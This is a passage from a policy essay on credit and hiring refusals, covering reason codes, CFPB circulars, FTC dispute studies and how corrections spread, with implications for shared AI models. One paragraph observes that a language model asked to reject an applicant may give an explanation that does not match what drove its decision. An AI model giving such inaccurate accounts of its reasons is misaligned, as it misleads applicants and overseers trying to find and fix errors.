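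GAO also compared people who had ordered a report because of an adverse action with everyone else. The standard errors in its *Credit Reporting Literacy Survey Data* (2005) imply that the first group made up roughly 8% of the sample. The same method gives 32% for people who had obtained their score, which fits GAO's "about a third". Whether 8% is good depends on how many people lenders had refused. If a fifth of adults had ever received a refusal notice, about two in five of them ordered their file, but if half had, fewer than one in six did.

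People who ordered the file after an adverse action were not much better informed about what to do next. About 58% of them did not know which government agency takes complaints about a bureau, compared with 63% of the rest, a gap within the survey's margin of error.

A Harris Interactive poll from about the same time had a similar result. According to CU Times' *More consumers checking personal credit reports before making credit based activities* (2004), 70% of people who had obtained their report had neither been refused credit nor suspected identity theft, so refusals prompted fewer than a third of these checks.

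None of these figures measures how many people read a refusal notice and understood it. The surveys also predate the 2010 law that required notices to include the credit score, so people may respond differently now.

Some people never get a notice because they don't apply. The economist Carlos Ladeira found that people who believe they have a low credit score are about 27% more likely, other things being equal, to expect a refusal and stay out of the market. If a false debt has lowered someone's score, an early refusal may discourage later applications that would have produced more notices. Those people have to check their files unprompted. In *Credit Checkup* (2024), a Consumer Reports survey, 44% of people who checked their files for the survey reported at least one error.

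In an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021, *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*) sent some of the borrowers messages saying that their FICO score was available to view. They made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose.

So a short personal message can change what people do. But the borrowers had not recently been refused a loan, the messages gave no reasons for a decision, and the study measured payment habits and credit scores, not whether errors in files were corrected. Joan Pruitt, the applicant with another woman's $2,300 debt on her record, could respond to a low score by paying every bill on time for a year, but that would not remove the debt.

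A lender could test more specific notices at little cost by sending half its refused applicants the usual letter and the other half a letter that also named the account behind each reason. The credit bureaus could then count how many people in each half ordered their free report, disputed an item and got it changed. If naming the account doubled the number of corrections, the case for more specific notices would be strong. If it made no difference, better letters would probably not help much with shared AI models either.

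### From a points score to a reason code

A notice's usefulness also depends on how the lender picks the reasons it lists. Picking them is easy for a simple score. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, describes a basic model in which everyone starts with 800 points and loses 25 for each late payment or credit inquiry. Someone with four late payments and two inquiries scores 650. They lose 100 points for late payments and 50 for inquiries, so late payments come first on the list.

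Most scorecards instead award points for each factor, and the lender needs a benchmark to decide which factors counted against the applicant. Suppose Pruitt's lender accepts anyone with at least 190 points.

| Factor | Maximum | Pruitt | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debts and late payments | 100 | 40 | 60 | 85 |
| Length of credit history | 70 | 20 | 45 | 40 |
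| Balances compared with limits | 80 | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| Recent applications for credit | 50 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 300 | 145 | 190 | 220 |

The official interpretation of Regulation B gives two example methods for choosing the reasons for a refusal. One compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed. Pruitt falls short of them by 25 points on length of history, 20 on debts and 5 on balances, so her letter would list "limited credit experience" first. The other compares her with all applicants. Her largest shortfall is then 45 points on debts, so debts would come first. Lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

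Both letters mention her debts, which she needs to check. Without the false debt, she would get the full 100 points for that factor and 205 in total, enough for the loan. But a reader who takes the first reason listed as the main one might respond to the first method's letter by waiting until her history is longer.

Reason codes work fairly well here because each factor is worth the same number of points regardless of the rest of the file, and all four factors come from a file that Pruitt can see. The code is vague, but she can tell from it which part of the file to check.

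### When the model does not add up points

A machine learning model usually has no fixed points. An unpaid debt may barely matter for someone with a long history and low balances, but count heavily against someone without them. Suppose a lender replaces its scorecard with a model like this and refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 15%. Pruitt has three marks against her: the false debt, a short history and high balances. The model would make these predictions for her and for otherwise identical applicants:

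| Marks against the applicant | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Debt | 6% |
| Short history | 10% |
| High balances | 8% |
| Debt and short history | 22% |
| Debt and high balances | 20% |
| Short history and high balances | 12% |
| All three (Pruitt) | 30% |

One way to rank the reasons is to add each mark alone to an applicant who has none. A short history raises the risk by 6 percentage points, high balances by 4 and the debt by 2, so the debt ranks last.

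Another way is to start with Pruitt's record and remove each mark. Removing the debt lowers her risk by 18 points, removing the short history lowers it by 10, and removing the high balances lowers it by 8, so the debt now ranks first.

The Shapley value, a popular compromise from game theory, adds the marks in every possible order, six in this case, and averages the increase each one brings. The debt gets 10.7 points, the short history 8.7 and the high balances 6.7. Together they account for the whole 26-point gap between 4% and 30%.

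All three calculations are correct, but they answer different questions, and only the question of what happens when a mark is removed is much use to someone looking for an error. Removing the debt lowers Pruitt's risk to 12%, and she gets the loan. Removing either of the other marks leaves her risk at 20% or more. Adding marks one at a time ranks the debt last, even though it is the only mark whose correction would reverse the refusal.

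A letter could list all three marks, but some models have hundreds of inputs, and letters normally give no more than four reasons. Suppose the false debt enters the model as two inputs, the number of debts in collection and the amount owed, each with a Shapley value of 6. If four other inputs have values of 9, 8, 7.5 and 7, the letter would mention neither debt input. If the lender had combined the two, the debt would have come first with 12. Whether Pruitt hears about the debt can therefore depend on how the lender groups its inputs.

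A refused applicant may also be unable to check the data the model used. Pasquale imagines a lender that trains a model on 500 facts about each of 100,000 people, including the websites they visit, their groceries, their music playlists and their arrest records. The lender also cleans the data, for example by deleting a record of fifty visits to the New York Times website in one day as an apparent browser glitch. An applicant refused by this lender could get an accurate reason, such as her playlists, and still have no file to inspect.

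Regulators have not settled which explanation method is right. The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, a blog post that the agency has since archived, notes that the official example methods date from 1982 and that lenders may be unsure how to apply them to AI. The post also lists the accuracy of explanation methods among the questions the agency wanted to explore. FinRegLab, a research group that studies technology in lending, recommends in its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) that lenders validate each explanation method in the setting where they use it. An obvious way to check whether a method helps people find errors would be to take past refusals, change the fact that the method ranked first, and see how often the model changes its answer.

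Explanations written by a language model need this check even more. A scorecard's reasons come from the same calculation as its score. But if an employer asks a language model to accept or reject an applicant and then explain why, nothing ensures that the explanation matches what drove the decision. The stated reason might be a lack of management experience. The employer could add five years of management to the résumé and run it through the model again several times. If the model kept rejecting the applicant, the stated reason was not the deciding one.

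It would also have to change facts that the explanation left out. Bone and colleagues detected language models' bias against older applicants by varying the graduation date. A rejected applicant who got a letter about skills could not see this bias.

Banks have little official guidance on this. In 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised its guidance on managing model risk but left out generative AI because it is new and changing quickly. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported in November that the OCC is giving bank examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

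Knight concludes, more radically, that AI lending is "fundamentally irreconcilable" with refusal notices and that Congress or the regulators should relax the rules for it. He thinks the average applicant would not understand the true reasons, and that having to disclose them could make lenders give up models that help people with no credit record. He cites a study by the data company LexisNexis, which found that conventional scoring could not rate 41% of people in historically underserved minority groups, compared with 24% of the general population. The company's alternative score could rate 81% of the people it was tried on.

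That is a real benefit, but much of it seems to come from the data and not from a model's complexity. Another study that Knight cites reviewed more than four million credit files and found that adding utility and telephone payments would make over 70% of the unscorable files scorable. A lender could give points for paying the electricity bill and still explain a refusal in the ordinary way. Collecting more data about someone also makes it more likely that some of it is wrong, which makes a usable notice more valuable.

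### The 2022 and 2023 circulars

The CFPB took the opposite view from Knight. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they owe applicants specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision (CU Times, *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning*, 2022). Dankworth and colleagues quote the agency's position that lenders are not excused because their technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand."

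The second circular dealt with the sample forms. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the regulation's form lists 23 reasons and one open-ended one, and a lender might be tempted to tick the closest match. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders may not rely on the checklist when its reasons do not specifically and accurately identify why they refused. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too general. Neither circular gave lenders a method for ranking the reasons, so Pruitt's lender could have followed both and still put the false debt last.

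The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), the agency said that it now wants to issue guidance only where doing so reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting back its own enforcement. It criticised neither circular and called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but there is no sign that it has brought them back. In July 2026 the CFPB's page for the 2023 circular contained little more than a line saying that the content had been archived.

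The duty to give specific reasons still applies, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) points out that the withdrawal changed neither of these, nor the official interpretation. The CFPB did amend Regulation B in April 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. The rule ends disparate impact claims under the regulation, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes.

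Enforcement has weakened. The CFPB said it would not prioritise action against companies that depart from withdrawn guidance, which leaves more to other regulators, the states and private suits. Applicants can still use the circulars' arguments in court, and courts still cite FTC staff commentary on the Fair Credit Reporting Act that was withdrawn in 2011. But private suits are a poor substitute for an examiner who can test the model, because applicants can see when a reason is vague but have little cause to suspect one that is specific and wrong.

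### What a notice would need to reveal a shared model

Even a perfect list of reasons covers only one decision by one organisation. Someone refused by ten deployers needs to compare the refusal letters, so the letters must include information that can be matched across them.

A credit notice helps mainly by naming the bureau, which few people could do themselves. In a 2003 survey reported in Insurance Journal's *Poll* (2003), only 3% of Americans could name the three main bureaus unprompted, and presumably even fewer could name the companies that sell hiring software. Once Pruitt has the bureau's name, she can order her file and check its list of recent recipients to see which refusals may have relied on the same debt.

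Even in credit, refused applicants may not learn who supplied the information used against them. PYMNTS explains that a borrower refused over her rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record. If it did not come from a credit bureau, the lender has a duty to disclose the "nature of the information", which Dankworth and colleagues read as covering its type and not necessarily its source.

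A credit notice can also hide that several refusals came from the same formula. The Act lets the lender name whoever provided the score or the file behind it, so three refusals based on one FICO formula may name three different bureaus. This matters little if the error is a false debt, but it would matter a great deal if the error were in the formula.

| Item on the notice | Does credit law require it? | What it would show someone with several refusals |
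|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the data | Yes, if it is a credit bureau | The refusals may rest on the same file |
| Builder of the model | No, the supplier of the score or file is enough | The refusals may rest on the same model |
| Version of the model | No, only the date of the score | Which refusals came from a version with a known fault |
| Reference for the stored record | No, but the bureau's file lists recent recipients | Which refusals used the same test result or profile |

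Naming the AI vendor in a refusal notice would often not be enough to find the error, since one vendor may run hundreds of models, as pymetrics did. Suppose six employers reject someone, and all six letters list the same vendor and the same reference for a game session on 3 March, but only two list the same model version. If the applicant's screen froze during that session, all six rejections are suspect, although they came from five different models. If the vendor later finds that the version in the two matching letters gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment, it can tell which two rejections to review.

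The version would have to cover the settings as well as the model, because two employers using the same software with different cut-offs can reach different decisions about the same person. With a language model, changing the employer's instructions could matter as much as changing the model. From January 2027, Colorado will go further than federal law by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

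Printing the same reference on every letter would reduce applicants' privacy. Two employers that compared letters could see that they had rejected the same person, or learn that a current employee was looking for work elsewhere. The vendor could avoid this by giving each employer a different code for the letter. The applicant could enter her codes on the vendor's website to see the version and record behind each decision and check which ones matched. The single-use code that would help a vendor screen out false challenges could also be used for this.

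A vendor that deletes each application after scoring it could still state which model version it used, but nobody could rerun the decision to find out what went wrong.

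## Do disputes get errors fixed?

When someone disputes an error, the credit bureau and the company that supplied the information decide whether to change the file. The bureaus do not publish how often disputes lead to changes. The best evidence comes from a study that Congress ordered in 2003, in which about a thousand people checked their files with expert help and disputed what they thought was wrong.

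### The 2012 study

For the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), the agency's staff drew a random sample from the databases of the three nationwide credit bureaus and invited about 28,500 people from it to take part. People with low scores are less likely to reply, so the staff sent them more letters and offered them $75 instead of $25. About 3.9% of those who received an invitation took part, and 1,001 of them gave reliable information. Their credit scores closely matched the national distribution, which matters because files with low scores tend to contain more errors.

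Researchers from two universities ran the interviews. A trained assistant went through each participant's credit reports with them by telephone. If they found a possible error that could affect the participant's score, the assistant wrote a dispute letter to each bureau that reported it, and the participant signed and posted the letters. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new reports. FICO recalculated the score on each original report with only the disputed items changed, so a new card balance in the meantime did not affect the result.

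Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26%) disputed something. The bureaus made at least one change for 206 of them (79%), changing every disputed item for 97 people and some items for 109. They changed nothing for the other 56, but 13 of those people may never have posted their letters. Leaving them out would raise the 79% to 83%. The changes altered the credit scores of 129 people and moved 52 people (about 5% of all participants and 20% of those who disputed) into a better price tier for car loans.

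A better credit tier can save a borrower a lot of money. In May 2012 FICO listed interest rates on five-year car loans from about 3.7% for the best scores to 17.3% for the worst. On the $14,000 that Joan Pruitt wanted to borrow, that difference comes to about $5,650 over the life of the loan. Nobody in the study moved that far, but 39 people moved up one tier and 13 moved up two.

The 79% overstates how well the process worked, because it includes everyone who had at least one item changed by at least one bureau. The bureaus changed 56% of the disputed items about loans and other credit accounts, and 53% of those about debts in collection. Disputes like Pruitt's, over a collection account that belongs to somebody else, led to a change in 209 of 413 cases (51%).

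### What a change proves

The FTC treated every change as a confirmed error, but some of the original entries may have been correct. A bureau must delete an item that the furnisher fails to verify in time, and some furnishers may change whatever a customer disputes. An unchanged item can also be wrong. If the collector's database links the debt to the wrong Joan Pruitt, the collector can find the debt under her name and confirm it.

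If investigations reliably found the truth, the same dispute would end the same way at every bureau. Often it did not:

| Where the person disputed the item | Number of items | All bureaus made the change | All refused | Bureaus disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bureau | 558 | 60% | 40% | – |
| Two bureaus | 199 | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| All three bureaus | 177 | 31% | 38% | 31% |

The same assistant prepared all the letters about an item, so the difference in the bureaus' responses must have arisen after they received the letters. A collector may, for example, have answered one bureau and missed another's deadline. Pruitt's false debt is on file at all three bureaus, and only 31% of disputes like that ended with all three making a change.

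Disputes with the most at stake also seem to have gone worse. FICO calculated what each report would have scored if the bureau had made every change the person asked for. Scores would have risen by 25 points or more on 150 reports, but rose that much on only 62, or 41% as many. Smaller increases would have occurred on 193 reports and did occur on 133, or 69%. Partial corrections explain some of this, since a report that would have gained 60 points might gain only 15 if the bureau fixed one of three items. People may also be more tempted to dispute a true entry when it is hurting them badly.

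Some disputes probably succeed because credit bureaus must delete information that nobody can verify, as when a debt collector has lost the paperwork or doesn't reply. This rule would help less against an AI vendor. A vendor like pymetrics keeps its own record of each game session, so it can always confirm that the record exists, even if the applicant's screen froze halfway through.

### People whose disputes failed

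After the 2012 study, 165 people still had at least one disputed item on their files. Of these, 121 took part in a follow-up study that the FTC published in 2015. Thirty-seven (31%) accepted that the original information was correct. The other 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong, but half of them planned to stop disputing it.

If the people who skipped the follow-up felt the same way as those who took part, about 115 of the original 262 disputers (44%) still thought their files were wrong. Some of them were probably mistaken, and the follow-up did not determine who was right. But the disputers in this study had an expert to help them read the file and write the letter, which most people who dispute an item don't have.

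The FTC recommended that the bureaus improve how they tell people the result of an investigation. A better explanation could help because someone who sees the furnisher's evidence can accept it if it is sound, or point out that it concerns another person.

The follow-up also looked for negative items that had returned after a bureau removed them. It found two cases, about 1% of the people whose files had changed.

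### Why an industry study found fewer errors

The three bureaus had already commissioned their own study, which the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC) published in 2011. According to American Banker's *Credit Report Errors Are Rare, Industry-Funded Study Says*, the study found that less than 1% of credit reports contained errors whose correction raised the score by 25 points or more, and 0.5% contained errors large enough to affect the person's access to credit.

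PERC's researchers later compared the two studies and argued that the results are very similar after accounting for differences in method (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013, *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy*). The table shows the main figures. The last column is their estimate of what PERC would have found if everyone who noticed an error had disputed it, with the same success as those who did.

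| Share of all credit reports examined | FTC | PERC | PERC, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed over something that could affect the score | 19.3% | 5.4% | – |
| Score rose after a dispute | 6.6% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Score rose by 25 points or more | 2% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Moved to a better price tier | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

These percentages are shares of credit reports, and most people have three reports. The 2.2% of reports in the FTC study belonged to 5.2% of its participants. Most of PERC's participants checked only one bureau's report, so PERC could not calculate a similar share of people.

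PERC recruited from a market research firm's consumer panel, and 53% of its participants had credit scores above 800 on the scale it used, compared with 42% nationally. They also had less help than participants in the FTC study. They read a written guide, checked their reports alone and filed their own disputes. Only about two-thirds of those who found a possible error confirmed that they had disputed it, compared with 91% in the FTC study, where the assistant wrote the letters.

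The adjustment for people who did not dispute probably goes too far. When PERC asked the remaining non-disputers why, 61% said the error was too small or they were not sure it was an error. Their disputes would presumably have raised fewer scores. The FTC figures are therefore the better guide to how common harmful errors are, given the study's sample and the help its participants received.

The bureaus changed 86% of the reports that PERC's participants disputed, compared with 70% in the FTC study. People who have to write their own letters may pursue only the clearest errors. If so, helping them leads to more disputes and more corrections, but a lower success rate. A regulator that judged a bureau or an AI vendor only by the share of challenges that succeed could reward it for making challenges difficult.

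A 1992 industry study by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen followed people who had been refused credit. It found that 8% of them asked for their report and 2% disputed something in it, according to the FTC's summary. About 0.24% got the refusal reversed, or roughly one in eight of those who disputed. These figures predate the 1996 amendments, but they suggest that the dispute process helped few refused applicants mainly because 92% never asked for their report.

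Turner and colleagues point out that neither the FTC's study nor PERC's was designed to test the dispute process. Some furnishers change any item a customer disputes, and others trust their own records over the customer's bank statements. Because nobody knows which practice is more common, the number of changes could overstate or understate the number of errors.

One proposal is to add false entries to credit reports and see how many people notice them. A regulator could test the dispute process in a similar way by creating files for imaginary people, planting some false debts and some true ones, and disputing them all. It would then know how many errors the investigations caught and how many accurate records they deleted. This would be easier with an AI vendor, because the regulator could submit applications for imaginary people through the ordinary form.

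### What the bureaus report to the CFPB

No later study has repeated the FTC's experiment. The regular figures now come from the credit bureaus' reports to the CFPB, which cover complaints from people who say they have already disputed an error.

For each complaint, a bureau can record whether its first investigation found that the furnisher had made an error. According to the CFPB's December 2025 report, which concentrates on January 2024 to June 2025, only Equifax recorded any such errors. Experian and TransUnion probably either do not fill in the field or do not determine whose mistake it was when they investigate. Disputes led to changes so often in the FTC study that furnishers cannot have been faultless in every complaint the two bureaus handled.

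The data don't help the CFPB find furnishers that often send Experian or TransUnion false records. Similarly, an AI vendor that corrected individual profiles without recording where each error came from might never notice that most of the errors came from one data supplier.

The CFPB also counted the replies that a bureau had used, nearly word for word, more than 1,000 times. The bureaus differ in how much they rely on such replies. A thousand people with the same problem may deserve the same answer, so a standard reply doesn't prove that nobody investigated. But it can't address evidence that only one person has. When the bureaus told Rebecca Sheppard, the Colorado accountant, that her ex-husband's student loan was hers, none of them addressed the documents she had sent.

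Since 2022, TransUnion has taken about 40 days on average to answer a complaint, and Equifax has taken about as long. Experian has taken almost the full 60 days allowed since early 2023. In the latest months of the data, all three averaged more than 50 days. People must now also wait 45 days before they complain, so someone who follows the rules could wait more than three months in total. By then, a car dealer or landlord will probably have chosen someone else.

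### Relief rates with and without an order

When a company closes a complaint by doing something for the person, it marks the complaint as closed with relief. For a credit bureau, this usually means changing the file. In March 2026, ProPublica tracked the share of complaints closed with relief. Under the Biden administration, that share rose to about ten times its 2020 level for credit reporting complaints. The CFPB criticised the bureaus' handling of complaints in 2022, and they began to give more individual answers.

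The credit bureaus' relief rates diverged after the Trump administration took control of the CFPB in February 2025, froze its investigations and dropped enforcement cases. Experian granted relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 but in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025, and by October it was granting relief about half as often as before. Equifax's rate did not drop similarly.

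Equifax had agreed to a consent order, a settlement with legal force, days before the change of administration. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) followed a review of the company's dispute process. The CFPB found that Equifax had ignored documents that people sent with their disputes, let deleted errors back into files and sent people confusing letters about the results. It also criticised the company's "excessive deference to furnishers", according to the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. (The order also dealt with wrong credit scores that a software fault caused in 2022.)

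Equifax paid a $15 million penalty, about a dollar for each dispute it received in 2021. The reforms it accepted may matter more. Goodwin's *CFPB Resolves Allegations of Improper Investigations of Credit Reporting Errors* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists several. Equifax must set up:

- procedures to keep deleted errors from returning;
- a system to identify repeat disputes from the same person;
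- a process for disputes about bankruptcy records;
- standard letters that explain its decisions;
- an audit programme to check how it handles disputes.

ProPublica adds that Equifax agreed to improve its online dispute form, avoid relying on faulty information from creditors, and not automatically dismiss repeat disputes. It had about a year to make many of the changes and must comply for five years after that.

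The contrast between the bureaus is more informative than the fall at Experian or TransUnion alone, because the bureaus receive many of the same complaints. If the falls had come from credit repair firms sending more bad complaints, Equifax's rate should have fallen too.

Equifax and TransUnion make the fairest comparison. The CFPB had approved a similar action against TransUnion in July 2024, but the two sides had not settled when the administration changed, and the talks soon stopped. Timing may have had a lot to do with why Equifax ended up under an order and TransUnion did not.

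This evidence is limited because it covers only three companies, and each decides for itself what to call relief. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints that lack enough documentation to an internal channel, so it may have helped some people whose relief the CFPB's data don't show. Equifax's order does not specifically mention complaints to the CFPB, and much of the work it required was not due until about the end of 2025. Equifax's rate may therefore have held steady that year more because it knew the regulator could punish it than because its procedures had improved.

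The CFPB was suing Experian over its handling of disputes throughout 2025, yet Experian's relief rate fell furthest, so the data do not simply compare enforcement with no enforcement. The pattern fits the idea that a binding order works better than an unresolved lawsuit, but a change in how Experian classifies complaints could produce the same result. The CFPB noted that as Experian reported less relief, it made more use of administrative responses, which do not address the person's concern.

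The success rate of ordinary disputes also remains unpublished, and it can differ greatly from the relief rate on complaints, because people who complain to the CFPB have usually had a dispute fail already. Suppose 1,000 people dispute real errors with a bureau, which corrects 700, and 100 of the other 300 complain. If the bureau grants relief to 20 of them, it has fixed 720 errors in all. If it grants relief to one, it has fixed 701. The relief rate falls from 20% to 1%, but the share of errors fixed falls only from 72% to 70%. Experian's handling of ordinary disputes may therefore have stayed much the same, or it may have got worse too.

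Publishing the missing number would take the bureaus little extra work, because they already have to record the result of each dispute to tell the person who filed it. A law on shared AI models could require each vendor to report how many challenges it received, how many led to a change, and how many of those changes reversed a decision.

### Thirty-two seconds per item

In 2021, according to ProPublica, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items. If each worked 2,000 hours that year, they had about 32 seconds per item.

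That average assumes staff handled every item, but software may have settled many without them. If it settled nine in ten, the staff would have had about five and a half minutes for each of the rest. The furnishers also spent time on their own investigations. TransUnion says it has since added staff, but would not tell ProPublica how many.

Still, 171 people probably could not have read the evidence that came with millions of disputes. Spending ten minutes on every item would have taken about 3,200 workers. Pruitt's proof of her past addresses is useful only if somebody compares it with the address on the debt. If the bureau just forwards her dispute and accepts the collector's answer, the collector is in effect checking its own work.

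Language models can now do some of this reading, which weakens the argument that thorough investigations need thousands of staff. A bureau could have a model compare the enclosed documents with the disputed record and pass any conflict to a person. The bureau would have to test the model on disputes with known answers, because a model that wrongly dismissed one kind of document would do so for everyone who sent it.

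### The lawsuit against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025. In its case summary, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the agency alleges that Experian routinely sent disputes to the company that had supplied the information and accepted its answer, even when Experian had evidence that the company was unreliable. The agency also alleges that Experian failed to delete items that nobody could verify, gave people inadequate notice of the results and let deleted accounts return when a new company reported them. Experian denies the allegations and told ProPublica that it investigates "every consumer dispute thoroughly."

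According to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), the CFPB dropped six other credit reporting cases, all begun between January 2021 and July 2024, while continuing this suit.

In May 2025 the judge let most of the CFPB's claims against Experian under the Fair Credit Reporting Act proceed. Experian had argued that the CFPB had to show that the disputed information was wrong. *District court grants partial CFPB win in credit reporting case* (2025), a summary by another law firm, Orrick, explains that private plaintiffs must show an inaccuracy but the judge did not hold the CFPB to that standard. The CFPB can therefore challenge a poor investigation process without proving that each person's information was wrong.

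But the judge dismissed two claims under a separate consumer protection law, which alleged that Experian acted unfairly by failing to pass on people's disputes in full and by simply adopting the furnishers' answers. In the judge's view, the CFPB had only speculated that these practices left errors in files. Without a study that plants known errors, it is difficult to show how often a thin investigation reaches the wrong answer. The CFPB revised its complaint in August and now stresses that Experian relied on furnishers it had reason to distrust.

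Private plaintiffs also face court decisions that excuse a bureau if it can describe the dispute as "legal" or if the error is not "objective and verifiable." The National Consumer Law Center (2026) objects to these decisions. Sheppard's claim that her ex-husband alone owes the student loan might count as "legal", although the loan's account manager agrees with her.

On 22 October 2025 the judge also allowed the CFPB's older claims, some going back to 2018, to proceed. Orrick's *District court allows CFPB’s amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025) reports that Experian filed its answer on 3 November, raised nine defences and asked for a jury trial. The judge struck out some of those defences in January 2026. In July the CFPB still listed the case as in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Experian's records could show how many of its disputes end in a correction, though the public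 may not see them unless the case goes to trial.

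## Do corrections reach everyone who relied on the error?

A successful dispute changes one credit bureau's file. The same error may remain in the records of the furnisher, the other bureaus and background check companies, and lenders may already have refused the person because of it. Nobody seems to publish figures on how often corrections reach these other companies, so the evidence comes mostly from enforcement cases and lawsuits.

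### The furnisher's own records

A company can fix a customer's account and still report the error to credit bureaus. One woman says her card issuer refunded late fees and interest, but her credit report still showed a growing balance and a charge-off, a debt the lender has written off as a loss. The credit bureaus she sued argued that her dispute was really about the terms of her card. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let the case go ahead because she was disputing facts that could be checked, according to Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026).

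Furnishers also tend to correct one record at a time. John Albanese, a consumer lawyer, argues in *Big Data & Big Errors* (2021) that they often don't ask what caused an error or who else it affects. In spring 2020, Congress suspended payments on federal student loans and required furnishers to report each suspended payment as if the borrower had made it. Great Lakes, a student loan servicer, instead reported that millions of borrowers had chosen to defer their payments. According to Albanese, the credit scores of as many as five million people dropped.

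A dispute by one of those borrowers could have fixed one entry and left millions of others wrong. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also gives a furnisher little reason to check other records for the same error, because people generally can't sue a furnisher that corrects the disputed record within 30 days.

The credit bureaus are better placed to see such patterns because they receive disputes about every furnisher. A 2015 settlement with 31 states required them to monitor furnishers and give the states a list of problem furnishers on request. But in its 2025 order against Equifax, the CFPB found that the company had no process for considering a furnisher's wider problems when handling an individual dispute.

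### The other bureaus

If a furnisher's investigation finds an error, the law requires it to tell every nationwide bureau it supplied. The 2012 FTC study allows a rough check on whether corrections reach every bureau. When people disputed an item with all three bureaus and succeeded with at least one, another bureau kept the item half the time. When they disputed an item with two bureaus and succeeded with at least one, the other kept it a third of the time.

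In some of these cases, no one broke a rule. When a bureau deletes an item because the furnisher never replied, there is no finding of error for the furnisher to pass on. The items that remained may also have been accurate.

The study also can't show how well a correction spreads from one bureau to the others, because each participant wrote to every bureau that listed the item. To measure that, researchers would have to dispute errors with only one bureau and check the files at the other two a few months later. Until somebody does, Joan Pruitt would be wise to dispute the false debt with all three bureaus.

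### Deleted items that return

The 1% rate of returned items in the FTC's 2015 follow-up study came from only two people, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.5%. The FTC described the study as the last in its series, and no newer rate seems to exist.

The CFPB put Equifax's workload at about 765,000 disputes a month. If half of them led to a change and just 1% of those changes were later reversed, about 46,000 corrections a year would fail at Equifax alone.

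The CFPB's order, whose findings Equifax neither admitted nor denied, describes how deleted items came back. Equifax usually hid a deleted item but kept a record of it, so that its system could recognise the item if a furnisher sent it again. Sometimes it erased the item completely, which left nothing to compare a new entry with. Even when it kept a record, it generally blocked a new entry only if certain details matched almost exactly.

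Selling the debt could defeat that check. Suppose the collector deletes the $2,300 debt from Pruitt's file, then sells the account with her address still attached. The buyer reports the debt under its own name, and Equifax's rules treat it as a new account. The law forbids such a sale only after identity theft. Furnishers could also undo a correction by sending a bulk file that overwrites it.

Pruitt would then have to start again, because Equifax had no code for disputes about returned items and treated them as new disputes. If someone sent more than two disputes about the same item within 90 days without new information, Equifax also presumed that the disputes were frivolous. A person whose corrections kept failing could therefore appear to be abusing the process.

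A coding mistake at Equifax in March 2022 duplicated disputed collection debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. It also found 10,000 more duplicates, some dating back to January 2020. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle claims over duplicated collection entries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026).

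Under the order, Equifax must write matching rules that can detect a deleted debt when a different furnisher reports it. It must also keep everything about each dispute in one record for three years, so that staff can see whether a customer has won the same dispute before.

### Companies that keep their own copies

Mortgage lenders often buy reports from a reseller, a company that merges files from several bureaus. The Act defines a reseller as keeping no database from which to produce new reports (§ 1681a(u)), so each new order should include the bureaus' latest corrections. Many tenant and employment screeners do keep databases, often of court records that they copied or bought in bulk. When a court seals an eviction case or erases a conviction, it updates its own register but not those copies.

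The FTC has brought several cases over old records. HireRight Solutions, an employment screener, paid $2.6 million in 2012 to settle charges that included reporting convictions that courts had expunged. AppFolio, which sold reports to landlords, paid $4.25 million in 2020 after the FTC alleged that it did too little to check the eviction and criminal records it bought from another company, and that some were older than the Act's usual seven-year limit. In October 2023 TransUnion agreed to pay $15 million over the accuracy of its screening reports, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*.

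These settlements cover the alleged conduct of three companies, but there is no published rate for the industry. A regulator could produce one fairly easily by ordering reports from the largest screeners on a thousand people whose cases a court had recently sealed, then counting how many reports still listed the case.

Correcting one screener's copy of a record does little to correct the copies other screeners hold. The furnisher's duty to pass on a correction covers only the nationwide bureaus, so a rejected tenant may have to dispute the same record with every screener that holds it. Tenants usually learn that a screener has the record only after another landlord turns them down.

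### Lenders that have already said no

After a credit bureau deletes disputed information, the person can have it notify lenders that recently received the old report. There seem to be no figures on how many people do this. The number is probably small, since they must first complete the dispute, then request the notice and name each recipient. A lender that receives the notice doesn't have to reconsider its decision.

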